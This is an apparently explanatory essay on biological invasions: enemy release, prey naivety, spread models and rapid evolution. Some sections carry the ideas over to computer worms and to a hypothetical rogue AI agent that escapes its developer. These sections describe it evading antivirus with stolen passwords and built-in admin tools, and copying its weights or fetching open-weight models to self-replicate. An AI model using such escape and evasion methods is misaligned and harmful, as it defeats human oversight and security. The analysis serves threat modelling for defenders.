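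These results are compatible. If insects eat 13% of a plant's leaves in Europe and 2% in Australia, the plant has escaped most of its damage. But if they also eat 2% of its Australian neighbours' leaves, this escape gives it no advantage over the plants it now competes with. Comparisons between ranges test whether a species has escaped its old enemies, but comparing it with natives is more relevant to whether it will displace them, and those comparisons support enemy release less often.

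### Whether less damage means faster growth

Less damage doesn't necessarily mean more plants. Suppose a plant drops 1,000 seeds on ground that has room for 20 seedlings. If insects eat 900 of the seeds, the other 100 are still enough to fill the space, so removing the insects wouldn't add any plants.

The best test is to keep enemies away from a species in both its old and new ranges and see where it benefits more. *Enemy release from the effects of generalist granivores can facilitate Bromus tectorum invasion* (Lucero, Schaffner and colleagues, 2019) reports such a test on cheatgrass, an annual grass from Eurasia and northern Africa that has taken over large parts of the Great Basin Desert in the western United States. The researchers sowed 100 seeds in each of many small wire cages, half of which had a hole that let rodents in. The table shows the average number of plants per cage a year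 later.

| Region | Rodents kept out | Rodents let in |
|---|---|---|
| Iran (native range) | 25.6 | 10.4 |
| Great Basin (introduced range) | 11.2 | 11.0 |

As enemy release predicts, rodents cut the number of cheatgrass plants by 59% in Iran and had no detectable effect in the Great Basin, where they tended to eat the seeds of native grasses rather than cheatgrass. But where rodents could get in, as they can in nature, about the same number of cheatgrass plants established in both regions. Something else, perhaps the weather, made the Great Basin sites less favourable that year, and the lower losses to rodents only made up for that. The experiment also measured establishment over one year, not population growth.

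The evidence from soapbush, a tropical shrub, is clearer. It grows only in open places in its native Costa Rica but has also invaded the shaded forest floor in Hawaii. DeWalt and colleagues protected plants from fungi and insects in both places, which improved growth and survival only in the shade in Costa Rica. Soapbush's enemies seem to keep it out of the forest in Costa Rica, and their absence probably lets it into the forest in Hawaii. European beachgrass is a counterexample. It has 90% fewer species of harmful root nematodes (tiny worms) and 33% fewer root fungi in California than in the Netherlands, but Beckstead and Parker found no sign that its California population benefits.

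Experiments in the new range alone can only show that enemies matter to a plant. *Release from aboveground enemies increases seedling survival in grasslands* (Brian, 2025) describes painting pesticide by hand on more than 1,500 seedlings of 16 species in Minnesota. Protection from insects and fungi raised their survival by over 50%, so an introduced plant that arrived without enemies could gain a great deal in its first months.

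Some invaders succeed despite their enemies. Allen, Waller and colleagues (2021), in *Exotic plants accumulate and share herbivores yet dominate communities via rapid growth*, set up 160 small grassland communities with up to 20 species of plant-eating invertebrates. These animals reduced the total weight of the introduced plants by 31% but had no detectable effect on that of the natives. Above ground, the introduced plants still weighed 5.8 times as much as the natives, apparently because they grew so fast.

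In *When the novelty wears off*, Dickie, Allen and Waller (2025) argue that fast-growing invasive plants may even benefit from their enemies. These plants can feed large populations of insects or fungi, which then spread to slower-growing natives and harm them more. Their mathematical model shows that this can happen even when the two plants don't otherwise compete. But Allen and colleagues attributed the invaders' dominance in their experiment to growth rather than to shared enemies, so the idea needs more field evidence.

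Ecologists have therefore confirmed the loss of enemies much more often than its effect on populations. This is partly because a researcher can count parasites from published records, while measuring population growth on two continents takes years. The effect also depends on which enemies are missing and what else limits the species. Brian and Catford (2023), in *A mechanistic framework of enemy release*, describe the benefit as the product of three factors: the impact of enemies, their diversity and the host's adaptation. The benefit is therefore close to zero if any one factor is. They found that over 80% of meta-analyses ignored conditions that could change the result, such as how long ago the species arrived.

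Enemy release also assumes that introduced species do better abroad than at home. *Abundance of introduced species at home predicts abundance away in herbaceous communities* (Firn, Moore and colleagues, 2011) compared 26 plant species at 39 sites in eight countries and found that they were, on average, about as abundant at home as abroad. Large increases were unusual, though cheatgrass is much more abundant in North America than in Eurasia. The average can hide a few dramatic cases like this, which are the ones people worry about. But many introduced plants may be common abroad simply because they tend to be common wherever they grow.

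### Putting enemies back

If a species spreads because its enemies are missing, introducing enemies should stop it. Biological control is the deliberate use of a living enemy against a pest. Its best-known success was against prickly pear in Australia.

Settlers had brought several of these American cacti to Australia for hedges and to breed the insects that produce cochineal dye. By 1925 prickly pear covered about 24 million hectares of Queensland and New South Wales, about the area of the United Kingdom, and farmers had abandoned much of the land. Poisoning or digging up the cacti cost more than the land was worth. That year, the entomologist Alan Dodd sent about 3,000 eggs of the moth *Cactoblastis cactorum* from Argentina. Its caterpillars tunnel through the cactus pads, and rot then kills the plant. Workers bred the moth and distributed more than two billion of its eggs. By 1933 most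 of the dense stands had collapsed. Moth numbers crashed once the food ran out, and some cacti regrew before the moth population recovered and reduced them again. The cacti and the moth have since persisted at low densities.

The moth's effect is beyond reasonable doubt, because the cactus collapsed over a vast area soon after the moth arrived. The Australian success shows that an enemy can control an invader, but it does not show that the cactus had spread through enemy release. The main pest, *Opuntia stricta*, comes from the coasts of the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean, while the moth comes from South America, so the moth was not an enemy that the cactus had left behind. The moth may even have worked so well because the cactus had never evolved defences against it.

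The moth later reached the cactus's native range. People released it in the Caribbean in the 1950s, and it turned up in Florida in 1989. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, rate its effect on *O. stricta* and several other native cacti in the region as major, and its effect on one rare Florida species as massive. Of 512 agents released against weeds, only four are known to have reduced populations of plants they weren't meant to attack. All the affected plants were cacti or thistles of the same genus as the target. Smaller effects could have gone unnoticed.

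Success is common against weeds and less common against insects. Schwarzländer and colleagues (2018) reviewed releases against 175 weeds worldwide. About 63% of releases led to an established population of the agent, and about two-thirds of the weeds came under at least some control. Cock and colleagues (2016) counted 6,158 introductions of insects against insect pests. About a third established and 10% gave satisfactory control. The two success rates aren't comparable, because the first is a share of target species and the second a share of introductions, and one pest can be the target of many introductions. Failures don't count strongly against enemy release either, since an enemy that never establishes can't reveal what it would have done. (Diseases can also control animals, as the myxoma virus did with rabbits in Australia.)

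### Prey that don't recognise danger

Peter Banks and Chris Dickman distinguished several levels of naivety in 2007. At the most basic level, an animal doesn't recognise the new predator as a threat and does nothing. At the second, it recognises the danger but responds in the wrong way. For example, the British water vole flees from American mink into its burrow, which would protect it from most native predators, but a female mink is slim enough to follow. At the third, the animal responds in the right way but not well enough, because the new predator hunts better than those the animal evolved with.

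In one experiment, marine iguanas in the Galápagos went from the first level to roughly the third. They had lived for millions of years with few predators, and let people walk up to them. Rödl and colleagues (2007) found that undisturbed iguanas had no hormonal stress response when a person chased them. After the researchers caught them once, the iguanas became stressed when chased and fled sooner, but still not soon enough to escape a dog or cat.

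If naivety is common, introduced predators should do more harm than native ones. Salo and colleagues (2007) combined field experiments that reduced or removed predators, and found that introduced predators suppressed prey about twice as strongly as native predators did. But most of the difference came from Australia, where foxes and cats have had huge effects. The experiments also measured numbers of prey, so they can't show whether the prey were naive or the predators were unusually capable.

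Direct tests of behaviour are more informative. In a meta-analysis of such tests, Anton and colleagues (2020) found that prey were naive on average in the sea and in fresh water, but not on land. Prey were most naive towards predators with no close relatives among the local species. A mouse that evolved with weasels, for example, may already respond suitably to a stoat.

Invaders can be naive too, since they meet predators new to them. *Prey naïveté rather than enemy release* describes one such case, an invasive spider facing a native predator.

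### The brown tree snake on Guam

The brown tree snake reached the Pacific island of Guam soon after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. The only native snake there was a small burrowing one, so the island's birds had no experience of a snake that climbs trees at night and eats eggs, chicks and sleeping adults. Birds disappeared from the south of the island first and the north last. Julie Savidge showed in 1987 that the losses had followed the snake's spread across the island, and found no evidence that pesticides or disease, which people had suspected for years, were the cause.

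Wiles and colleagues (2003) estimated that the snake severely affected 17 of the 18 native bird species they studied. Along their roadside survey routes, declines of at least 90% took an average of only 8.9 years.

Guam is the standard example of naivety, but nobody tested how its birds reacted to the snake before most of the birds were gone. Other conditions also favoured the snake. It had few predators on the island, which may have been a form of enemy release, and it could live on small lizards when birds became scarce. A predator that depends on one kind of prey usually declines along with it, but the snake stayed abundant and could go on to eat the last birds.

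### How fast natives adapt

Some animals learn to fear a predator within one lifetime. When wolves returned to the area around Yellowstone in the 1990s, the local moose had lived without them for decades. Berger and colleagues (2001) played recorded howls to the moose and found that mothers that had lost a calf to wolves became much more wary. This case is favourable to learning because the mother survives the attack, whereas a bird that a snake eats in its sleep has no chance to learn.

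Populations can also evolve a response. Blue mussels grow thicker shells when they detect a familiar crab. Freeman and Byers (2006) exposed mussels to the scent of the Asian shore crab, which had reached southern New England about 15 years earlier. Mussels from that region thickened their shells, but mussels from northern Maine, where the crab had not yet arrived, did not.

Most species probably adapt more slowly. Anton and colleagues estimated that naivety takes around 200 generations to wear off. For a bird with a three-year generation, that would be 600 years, but Guam's birds had about nine years, or three generations. Adaptation can therefore save a species only if some individuals survive long enough for it to happen.

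### Novel weapons

The novel weapons hypothesis applies a similar idea to competition. An invader may have some trait, often a chemical, that its old neighbours evolved to tolerate but its new ones did not. The main test cases are two knapweeds, Eurasian plants that have taken over large areas of grassland in western North America.

In 2000 Ragan Callaway and Erik Aschehoug grew diffuse knapweed in pots with three Eurasian grasses and three closely related American ones. The knapweed reduced the growth of the American grasses much more. The researchers then mixed activated carbon, which absorbs many chemicals, into the soil. This helped the American grasses but not the Eurasian ones, which suggests that knapweed roots release a chemical that only the Eurasian grasses tolerate. Critics later noted that activated carbon can also change nutrient levels and affect plant growth directly, so the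 result is not conclusive.

Three years later, Harsh Bais and colleagues proposed that the related spotted knapweed has a specific chemical weapon, catechin. They reported that knapweed roots release the compound, that it kills root cells in other plants, and that soil around knapweed contains plenty of it. Their explanation, which traced the invasion of a continent to a molecule, became very influential.

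Much of the evidence on catechin failed to replicate. Blair and colleagues (2006) found that spotted knapweed produced far less catechin than the original paper had reported, and that the amounts in soil were too small to explain the invasion. Perry and colleagues (2007) rarely found the compound in field soils. Duke and colleagues (2009) found it only weakly toxic to plants, if at all. Knapweed may still release some other harmful chemical, but catechin is no longer a convincing explanation for its success.

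The same plant, spotted knapweed, also shows evidence of enemy release. Torchin and Mitchell cite an experiment in which soil microbes from Europe reduced its growth more than microbes from its American range did. The plant could have benefited from missing enemies, a chemical weapon or both, and a map of its spread would look the same in each case.

### How well the hypotheses have held up

Jeschke and colleagues collected 371 published tests of six major hypotheses and classified each test as supporting its hypothesis, questioning it or undecided. They then compared roughly the earlier half of the tests with the later half.

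| Hypothesis | Number of tests | Share in support | Fall in support, earlier to later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasional meltdown | 30 | 77% | 41 points |
| Novel weapons | 23 | 74% | 25 points |
| Enemy release | 106 | 54% | 10 points |
| Biotic resistance | 129 | 29% | 5 points |
| Tens rule | 74 | 28% | 10 points |
| Islands are easier to invade | 9 | 11% | 25 points |

Jeschke and colleagues point out that the three best-supported hypotheses all concern how an invader interacts with its new surroundings, rather than the invader or the place alone. But the high scores for meltdown and novel weapons are based on few tests and have fallen steeply. Support for meltdown fell from about 97% to 56%, assuming the two halves were equal in size. All the tests of novel weapons were on land plants.

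Support for an idea may decline because journals prefer positive results while it is new and become interested in negative ones only once it is famous. Researchers also tend to start with the species in which an effect is most obvious. Either explanation would make later tests a better guide than earlier ones.

The score for enemy release combines tests of different steps in the hypothesis. Only 22 of the 106 tests examined whether an introduced species benefits from missing enemies, while most of the others compared numbers of enemies or amounts of damage. Only nine compared invasive species with introduced species that had not become invasive. This comparison matters because harmless introduced species may have lost their enemies too, in which case the loss can't explain why others spread. The scoring also counts studies without weighing the size of their effects, and its literature search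 ended in 2010. Since then, Dickie and colleagues have written that more of the evidence now goes against enemy release than supports it.

### Security tools as naive defenders

An AI agent that escapes its developer leaves some enemies behind. A company that hosts a model can monitor its use, block harmful requests and close accounts. An open-weight model on a hijacked computer faces none of these controls.

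That computer does have security software, but it may be checking for the wrong thing. The oldest kind of antivirus program compares files with a list of known malware. An agent that logs in with a stolen password and uses the computer's own administrative tools may leave nothing on the disk that matches the list. This is closer to naivety than to enemy release. Other tools look for unusual behaviour, and are more like a predator that eats whatever it can catch. They might well detect an agent copying itself, because a model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, far more than an ordinary worm.

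People can be naive in the same ways as prey. A security team might miss a rogue AI agent's intrusion altogether. The team might notice it but treat the agent as ordinary malware, wiping one machine while other instances keep the stolen passwords and return. Or the team might respond correctly but too slowly.

To measure how much protection existing defences give, researchers would have to run the same agent against the same computers with the defences on and off, a comparison like the one Lucero and colleagues made with rodents. The Palisade experiment tested only undefended computers. Researchers would also need to measure how much the defences reduce R, the average number of new instances that each instance starts. A count of the software's alarms, like a count of parasites, wouldn't show the effect on population growth.

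Defenders can adapt far faster than mussels or moose, which can't pass what they learn on to their whole species. Once a company identifies new malware, it can send a description to millions of computers within hours. A researcher stopped most of the spread of the WannaCry worm on the day it broke out by registering a web address that the worm checked before running. But that discovery was lucky, and an agent that can change its methods might not keep such a weakness for long.

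The counterpart of biological control would be to release a second self-spreading program to remove the first. The Welchia worm did this in 2003. It spread through the same Windows flaw as the Blaster worm, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted the networks it was supposed to protect. Unlike most biological agents used against weeds, it had no safety testing before its release.

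The faster the agents multiply, the faster defenders need to remove them. Suppose a population would double every three days if nobody interfered, and defenders remove a constant fraction of instances each day. Growth stops only if they remove half of any group of instances within three days. If removing half takes 10 days, the median time for companies to notice an intrusion according to Air and colleagues, the population still doubles about every 4.3 days. The owner of a hijacked TV box might never notice the intrusion.

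## How invasions spread across space and networks

The area a population covers depends on how quickly it grows and how far its members move. Ecologists usually start with a model in which organisms reproduce and wander at random.

### A front that moves at constant speed

Random wandering is slow because many steps cancel out. The average squared distance from the start grows in proportion to time, so getting twice as far takes four times as long. Skellam (1951), in *Random Dispersal in Theoretical Populations*, imagined a wingless beetle whose average squared displacement is one square yard per minute. After six months without rest, it would typically be only about 500 yards from its starting point, and it would need a million such seasons to get about 290 miles away.

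The diffusion coefficient, D, measures this kind of movement. On a flat surface, it is the average squared distance from the start divided by four times the elapsed time. If the average squared distance after a year is 100 square kilometres, D is 25 square kilometres per year.

Adding diffusion to the logistic equation gives a reaction-diffusion model:

∂N/∂t = rN(1 − N/K) + D(∂²N/∂x² + ∂²N/∂y²)

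Here N and K are numbers per square kilometre, and x and y are map coordinates. The first term on the right is local growth, and the second is the net movement from crowded places to emptier ones. In 1937 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that such a population settles into a front that advances at the speed

c = 2√(rD)

With r = 1 per year and D = 25 square kilometres per year, the front moves 10 kilometres per year.

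Skellam's derivation of this speed starts with one founder, which has about e^(rt) descendants after t years. The share of them more than a distance L away is e^(−L²/(4Dt)). The edge of the range is roughly the distance beyond which we expect to find just one individual, so we set the product of the two expressions equal to 1 and get L = 2t√(rD). The front moves at a steady speed because exponential growth makes up for how few individuals travel far.

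The carrying capacity doesn't appear in the formula because individuals at the front still have plenty of room. Speed depends on the square root of the growth rate, so cutting the growth rate by three-quarters only halves the speed.

### Muskrats and oaks

Skellam tested the theory on the muskrats that escaped near Prague in 1905. If a roughly circular range expands at constant speed, the square root of its area grows linearly with time. Skellam measured the areas on a map of the muskrats' successive boundaries and found approximately this pattern.

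A straight line supports a constant speed, but other processes could also produce a straight line. A stricter test needs separate estimates of r and D. Sharov (1995), in *Diffusion Models*, gives 0.2 to 1.1 per year for the muskrat's r and 51 to 230 square kilometres per year for its D, so the predicted speed is 6.4 to 31.8 kilometres per year. The observed speeds were 0.9 to 25.4 kilometres per year, which Sharov considers good agreement. The order of magnitude is right, but the predicted range is so wide that observed speeds could easily fall within it, and the slowest fronts still moved at only a seventh of the lowest predicted speed.

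The theory is also useful when it fails. In 1899 the botanist Clement Reid wondered how oaks had travelled some 600 miles to northern Britain after the last ice age, since most acorns fall close to the tree. For a species that reproduces in separate generations, the front's speed per generation is

c = a√(ln R)

where R is the average number of surviving offspring per parent, and a is the typical distance between parent and offspring (the square root of the average squared distance).

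Skellam chose the assumptions most favourable to fast spread, with 300 generations of oaks and nine million surviving offspring per tree. The front would then have moved 1,200 times a, the root-mean-square distance between parent and offspring. For the oaks to have spread as far as they did, a must have been at least half a mile. Skellam concluded that animals such as rooks must have carried the acorns, unless some oaks had survived the ice in sheltered British valleys.

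### Why invasions outrun the formula

The reaction-diffusion model assumes that dispersal distances follow a bell curve, in which very long journeys are extremely rare. Real organisms usually make more very short and very long journeys than this. *Dispersal Data and the Spread of Invading Organisms* (Kot, Lewis and van den Driessche, 1996) showed how much the long journeys affect an invasion's spread.

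One study fitted five curves to data on how far marked fruit flies had travelled, then used each curve to simulate an invasion with a growth rate of tenfold per generation. With four of the curves, including the bell curve, the invasion front soon moved at a constant speed. The fifth curve, which fitted the data best, has a "fat tail", meaning that the chance of a long journey falls more slowly than exponentially with distance. Its front kept accelerating. By the study's formula, this front was under 4 kilometres from the start after six generations and about 15 kilometres after twelve, whereas the bell curve gives less than 1 kilometre after twelve.

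This doesn't show that fruit fly invasions accelerate, because nobody had recorded a fly more than 0.38 kilometres from its release point and the crucial part of the curve was extrapolated. Kot and colleagues also point out that any real organism has a maximum range, so its invasion would eventually return to a constant, though perhaps high, speed. But five curves that look similar over the measured distances can give very different invasions, so short-range data are a poor basis for predicting spread.

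Wheat stem rust is a fungus whose airborne spores can travel very long distances. In 1923 it advanced north through the United States at about 54 kilometres a day. In 1925 it appeared almost simultaneously across 970 kilometres, probably because one wind system had dropped spores over the whole region.

Long jumps also start new colonies ahead of the front, and each colony has its own front. Suppose every front moves at 10 kilometres per year. A circular range with a radius of 100 kilometres gains about 6,600 square kilometres in the next year. The same area split into 100 circles, each with a radius of 10 kilometres, would gain about 94,000, or 14 times as much, provided the circles didn't overlap. Lewis and Pacala, in *Modeling and analysis of stochastic invasion processes*, found in simulations that populations spread in patches like these when some individuals disperse much farther than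 others.

People often carry invasive species long distances. Sahara mustard, an annual plant from Eurasia, was first found in the United States near Palm Springs, California, in 1927. Winkler, Chapin and colleagues estimate in *Multiple introductions and population structure during the rapid expansion* (2019) that its range covered about 500,000 square kilometres by 2015. A circle of that area has a radius of about 400 kilometres, which implies an average speed of about 4.5 kilometres per year. A typical seed would have to travel about 2 kilometres to produce that speed under Skellam's formula, even if every plant left 100 surviving offspring.

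Genetic data from 744 plants point to three separate introductions. Three circles with the same total area would reduce the required distance to 1.2 kilometres, which is still a long way for a seed to travel without help. The seeds have a sticky coating that probably helps them travel on vehicles, on animals and in water. The three genetic groups are mixed together across the region, as we would expect if seeds often travelled far.

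The number of one-kilometre squares where the mustard was recorded grew roughly exponentially, doubling about every 8.4 years. (The paper describes its logarithms as base 10, which would give a doubling time of 3.7 years. But one square in 1927 would then have become about 20 million by 2016, and there were only 2,915 records, so the logarithms must be natural.) Between the 40th and 80th years, growth at this rate multiplies the number of squares by 27, while a circle expanding at constant speed only quadruples in area. Part of the difference may come from botanists collecting more plants and from the mustard filling gaps within its range, so the increase in squares is weaker evidence of long jumps than the distance the mustard spread.

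Faster dispersal can also evolve at the front itself, which would speed up an invasion further.

### How an Allee effect can stop a front

Long jumps help much less if small groups die out. Suppose a species fills the land west of a line at its carrying capacity K, and the land to the east is empty. If its offspring disperse equally in both directions, the density at the line falls to K/2, because no newcomers arrive from the east to replace those that leave.

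In a simplified model by Kot and colleagues, a local population above the Allee threshold reaches carrying capacity by the next generation, and one below it dies out. The invasion front therefore advances if the threshold is less than half the carrying capacity and retreats if it is more than half. With a carrying capacity of 1,000 per square kilometre, a species with a threshold of 400 would spread, and one with a threshold of 600 would retreat.

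An invasion must also start over a large enough area, or dispersal thins it out below the threshold. With one of the fruit fly curves and a threshold of 20% of K, the initial population must occupy a strip at least 18 metres wide. Once the population exceeds that width, its front speeds up at first and then moves at a steady 33 metres per generation. Early acceleration therefore doesn't prove that dispersal is fat-tailed.

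Under the same threshold, the fat-tailed curve gives a constant speed of about 90 metres per generation, because a lone fly that lands far ahead can no longer start a colony. An isolated AI agent might not have this problem even if it needed others' help to break into computers, because agents can cooperate over any distance.

### Code Red

Physical distance matters little on a computer network. A program can contact a computer on another continent almost as easily as one next door, using its numerical internet address. The relevant distance is the number of connections and firewalls an intruder must get through.

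In July 2001, the Code Red worm attacked a flaw in Microsoft's web server software by trying one address after another. In the first version, which appeared on 12 July, a mistake made every copy generate the same list of "random" addresses in the same order. Most copies therefore contacted computers that other copies had already tried, and the worm spread slowly. A week later, a version appeared that gave each copy its own list. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 infected computers in less than 14 hours, with a peak of over 2,000 new infections per minute. Both versions exploited the same flaw, so almost all of the difference came from how the copies dispersed.

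The computers infected by the Code-Red worm were spread around the world, with 44% in the United States and 11% in South Korea. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, called geographical boundaries "meaningless" in such an attack.

That night, the security researcher Stuart Staniford worked out a model of the outbreak. Staniford (2001), in *Code-Red*, let a be the share of vulnerable computers that the worm had infected. If an infected computer finds r vulnerable ones per hour, a share a of these already have the worm, so only r(1 − a) are new. Hence

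da/dt = ra(1 − a)

This is the logistic equation, with the number of vulnerable computers as the carrying capacity. It fitted well because random scanning nearly satisfies its assumptions. Every infected computer could reach every vulnerable one, so the worm had no advancing front, and growth slowed only as uninfected targets ran out. The model leaves out repairs and treats all computers as equally fast, but neither simplification matters much during the first few hours.

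Staniford estimated the Code Red worm's growth rate, r, at 1.8 per hour, which implies a doubling time of 23 minutes. Moore, Shannon and Brown used 1.6, which implies 26 minutes. A later paper on another worm gives 37 minutes for Code Red without explaining the difference.

The worm stopped at midnight, as programmed, and started again on 1 August. By then owners had fixed many computers. Staniford (2001), in *CRv2 August 1st dynamics*, found that the model fitted again with r at only 0.7, and inferred that fewer than half as many computers were vulnerable as in July. But Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses that day, 77% of the July total. The model therefore fitted the shape of the curve without giving a reliable count of vulnerable computers.

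A third worm, CodeRedII, combined short and long jumps. It chose a completely random address an eighth of the time and otherwise tried addresses similar to its own, since computers on the same network often run the same software. Some plants spread in a similar way, dropping most of their seeds nearby and sending a few far away.

### Slammer

The SQL Slammer worm of January 2003 spread far faster. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm reached over 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

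| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | 4,000 bytes | 404 bytes |
| Attempts per second by each infected computer | 11 | About 4,000 |
| Doubling time | 23 to 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Computers infected | More than 359,000 | At least 75,000 |

The Slammer worm fitted into one small packet, and the flaw it exploited required no reply from the target, so an infected computer could send out copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. The Code Red worm spent most of its time waiting, because it had to open a connection and get a reply before sending each copy.

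For a worm that scans at random, the growth rate is roughly

r = sV/2³²

where s is the number of attempts per second, V is the number of vulnerable computers and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) is the number of possible addresses. For Slammer, 4,000 attempts and 75,000 vulnerable computers give a doubling time of about 10 seconds, close to the observed 8.5. For Code Red, the formula gives about 13 minutes, roughly half the shortest estimate in the table, perhaps because many attempts on vulnerable computers failed.

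Slammer followed the logistic curve only at first. After about three minutes, its copies were making 55 million infection attempts per second and had saturated parts of the network, so they competed for bandwidth. Many sites began to block the worm within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every computer it could, even though Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier.

### Why hubs make spread easier

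Some invaders can reach only some of the computers on a network directly. An email virus sends itself to the addresses in its victim's contact list, and an intruder with stolen passwords can enter only the systems that accept them. In such cases, the pattern of connections affects whether the infection persists.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), studied this with a model in which each computer is either healthy or infected. An infected computer passes the infection along each of its links at one rate and recovers at another, after which it can catch the infection again. Let λ be the first rate divided by the second. If every computer has k links, the infection persists only when λ is above about 1/k. If the number of links varies, the standard approximation for the threshold is

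λ_c = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of its square. Squaring gives great weight to hubs, which are computers with many links. A hub is more likely to catch an infection because so many links lead to it, and it then has more links along which to pass the infection on.

Suppose that 9,900 computers have 4 links each and 100 hubs have 100 each, for an average of about 5. If every computer had this average number of links, an infection would need a transmission rate above 0.20 to persist. The hubs, which are one percent of the computers, reduce this threshold to 0.043, about a fifth as high.

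In a scale-free network, links are spread so unevenly among nodes that ⟨k²⟩ keeps growing as the network gets larger, and the threshold falls towards zero. Almost any infection could then persist, though possibly at a very low level. In the network that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani analysed, with an average of six links per node, the infected share is about 2e^(−1/(3λ)), which is 7% at λ = 0.1 and 0.25% at λ = 0.05. They thought this could explain why many computer viruses of the late 1990s survived for months after antivirus software could remove them, yet never became common. Owners who didn't update their software could also explain some of that persistence.

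Later research showed that the threshold depends on what happens after an infection. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) found that when computers can be infected repeatedly, the threshold can vanish even in some networks where the formula gives a positive value. *Robustness and fragility of the susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemic models on complex networks* (2018) attributes this to hubs that stay infected long enough to reinfect one another. If recovery brings permanent immunity, the threshold vanishes only in the most uneven networks. Removing an intruder without fixing the flaw that let it in is therefore especially risky on a hub. (Real networks are also finite, so their thresholds are never exactly zero.)

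### Moving a model instead of a packet

An AI agent that copies its own weights must send far more data than Slammer did. A model with 9 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 4.5 gigabytes, about 11 million times the size of Slammer's packet. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, sending the model takes six minutes, compared with about 32 millionths of a second for the packet.

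A population of AI replicators couldn't double every few seconds over ordinary connections. But if every copy immediately sent another, the population could still double every six minutes, which is faster than the Code Red worm, or every hour at an upload speed of 10 megabits per second. Zhou and Freeman estimate a doubling time of days, which file size alone can't explain. Most of that time would have to go to finding suitable computers, breaking in and getting the model to run.

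The search alone could be slow. If the internet had 10,000 computers that were both vulnerable and powerful enough, an agent that tried random addresses at Code Red's rate would find about two a day, and the population would double every 7.5 hours. At Slammer's rate, it would find one about every two minutes. An agent might search more cleverly than a worm, for instance by looking up which organisations own powerful machines, but nobody has measured how quickly it could find suitable computers this way.

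The model's large size would make hubs less useful to the agents. A hub with a 100-megabit-per-second connection would need 100 hours to send the model to 1,000 suitable computers linked to it. *Collective versus hub activation of epidemic phases on networks* (2015) describes epidemic models in which an infected node divides a fixed output among its links. In these models, the epidemic threshold stays above zero even in scale-free networks.

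An agent could also spread without sending its weights to each new computer. It could break in with a small program and then download an open-weight model from a public website, or it could control the new computer from a server that already holds the weights. Its spread would then depend less on its own connection and more on the website or server, which defenders could block if they identified it in time.

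## Evolution after release and feral domesticated animals

An invader's growth rate and dispersal can change within decades, though the formulas for spread treat both as constants. They change because the individuals that survive best in the new place, or reach its edge first, tend to leave offspring like themselves.

### Cane toads

In 1935, people brought cane toads from Hawaii to north-eastern Australia to control insect pests. The toads spread west across the tropics, slowly at first and then much faster. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* (Shine, Alford and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads. Toads in their native French Guiana, in Hawaii and in eastern Australia moved little. Across tropical Australia, average daily movement rose from about 20 metres to about 200 metres at the invasion front.

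Suppose half the toads in a population travel 10 kilometres a year and the other half travel 20. After a year, every toad more than 10 kilometres beyond the old edge is fast. These toads can breed only with one another, so if speed is heritable, their offspring will be fast too, and the fastest of those will lead the next advance. Biologists call this spatial sorting. Unlike ordinary natural selection, it works even if fast toads have no more offspring than slow ones.

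The evidence points to evolution rather than just a reaction to the places the toads reached. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* reports that toads bred in a laboratory inherited their parents' speed and habit of travelling in straight lines. *The accelerating anuran* likewise found differences in how toads raised under the same conditions hop.

Faster dispersal didn't evolve everywhere. In Hawaii the toads had little empty habitat to expand into, and dry ground made long journeys risky. On Australia's east coast, where cold nights probably hold the toads back, the southern front still moves less than 10 kilometres a year. *It is lonely at the front* reports that relative leg length fell during the invasion and rose again only near the front, contrary to the popular story that the toads' legs kept getting longer.

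The same paper reports that the western front advanced 10 to 15 kilometres a year early on and over 60 later, an increase of four to six times. If toads turned at random and bred at a constant rate, moving ten times as far each day should have made the front advance ten times as fast. Dry country may explain part of the shortfall, since toads travel far mainly in wet conditions.

### Invasions in the laboratory

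Australia has only one western toad front, and nobody can rerun that invasion without evolution for comparison. Experimenters can make this comparison with small, short-lived species. In 2017 Brad Ochocki and Tom Miller let bean beetles spread along rows of connected patches for ten generations. In some rows, the beetles bred wherever they had settled. In others, they shuffled the beetles among the patches every generation, keeping the number in each patch the same, so that fast dispersers couldn't accumulate at the front. The unshuffled invasions spread 8.9% farther, and the distance they covered was 41 times as variable.

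A year earlier, Jennifer Williams and colleagues had run a similar experiment with thale cress, a small weed. They let some populations evolve and kept resetting the others to the original mix of genetic lines. After six generations, the evolving populations had spread 11% farther than the others across continuous habitat and 200% farther where there were wide gaps between patches. Evolution probably had a larger effect where there were gaps because only seeds that travelled unusually far could cross them.

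These experiments show that evolution can speed up an invasion, though the effect in continuous habitat was modest. The extra variability matters at least as much for forecasting. The population at the front descends from the few individuals that happen to lead the invasion, so the genes it carries depend on chance, and some may be useless or harmful.

Distance matters so little on a computer network that an AI population might have no invasion front along which agents are sorted by how fast they spread. Agents that copied themselves faster would still become more common, but through ordinary selection.

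### How a few founders can adapt

Selection requires heritable differences, and a small founding group carries only a sample of those in its parent population. Even so, ten animals, which carry 20 copies of each gene, keep on average 95% of the parent population's genetic diversity (the loss is 1/(2N) for N founders). The variants lost are mostly rare. A variant that makes up 1% of the copies in the parent population has an 82% chance of being absent from the group, compared with about 1% for a variant that makes up 20%.

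How quickly the population then grows matters more. A group that stays at ten animals for ten generations loses about 40% of its genetic diversity, whereas one that multiplies quickly keeps nearly all of what it started with.

Separate introductions can also restore genetic variety. Ragweed, a North American plant, reached Europe repeatedly from several parts of its native range, while ragweed in Australia came from a different mix of sources. *Rapid Parallel Adaptation in Distinct Invasions of Ambrosia Artemisiifolia*, using 443 plant genomes, found that the two invasive populations nevertheless adapted quickly and in similar ways.

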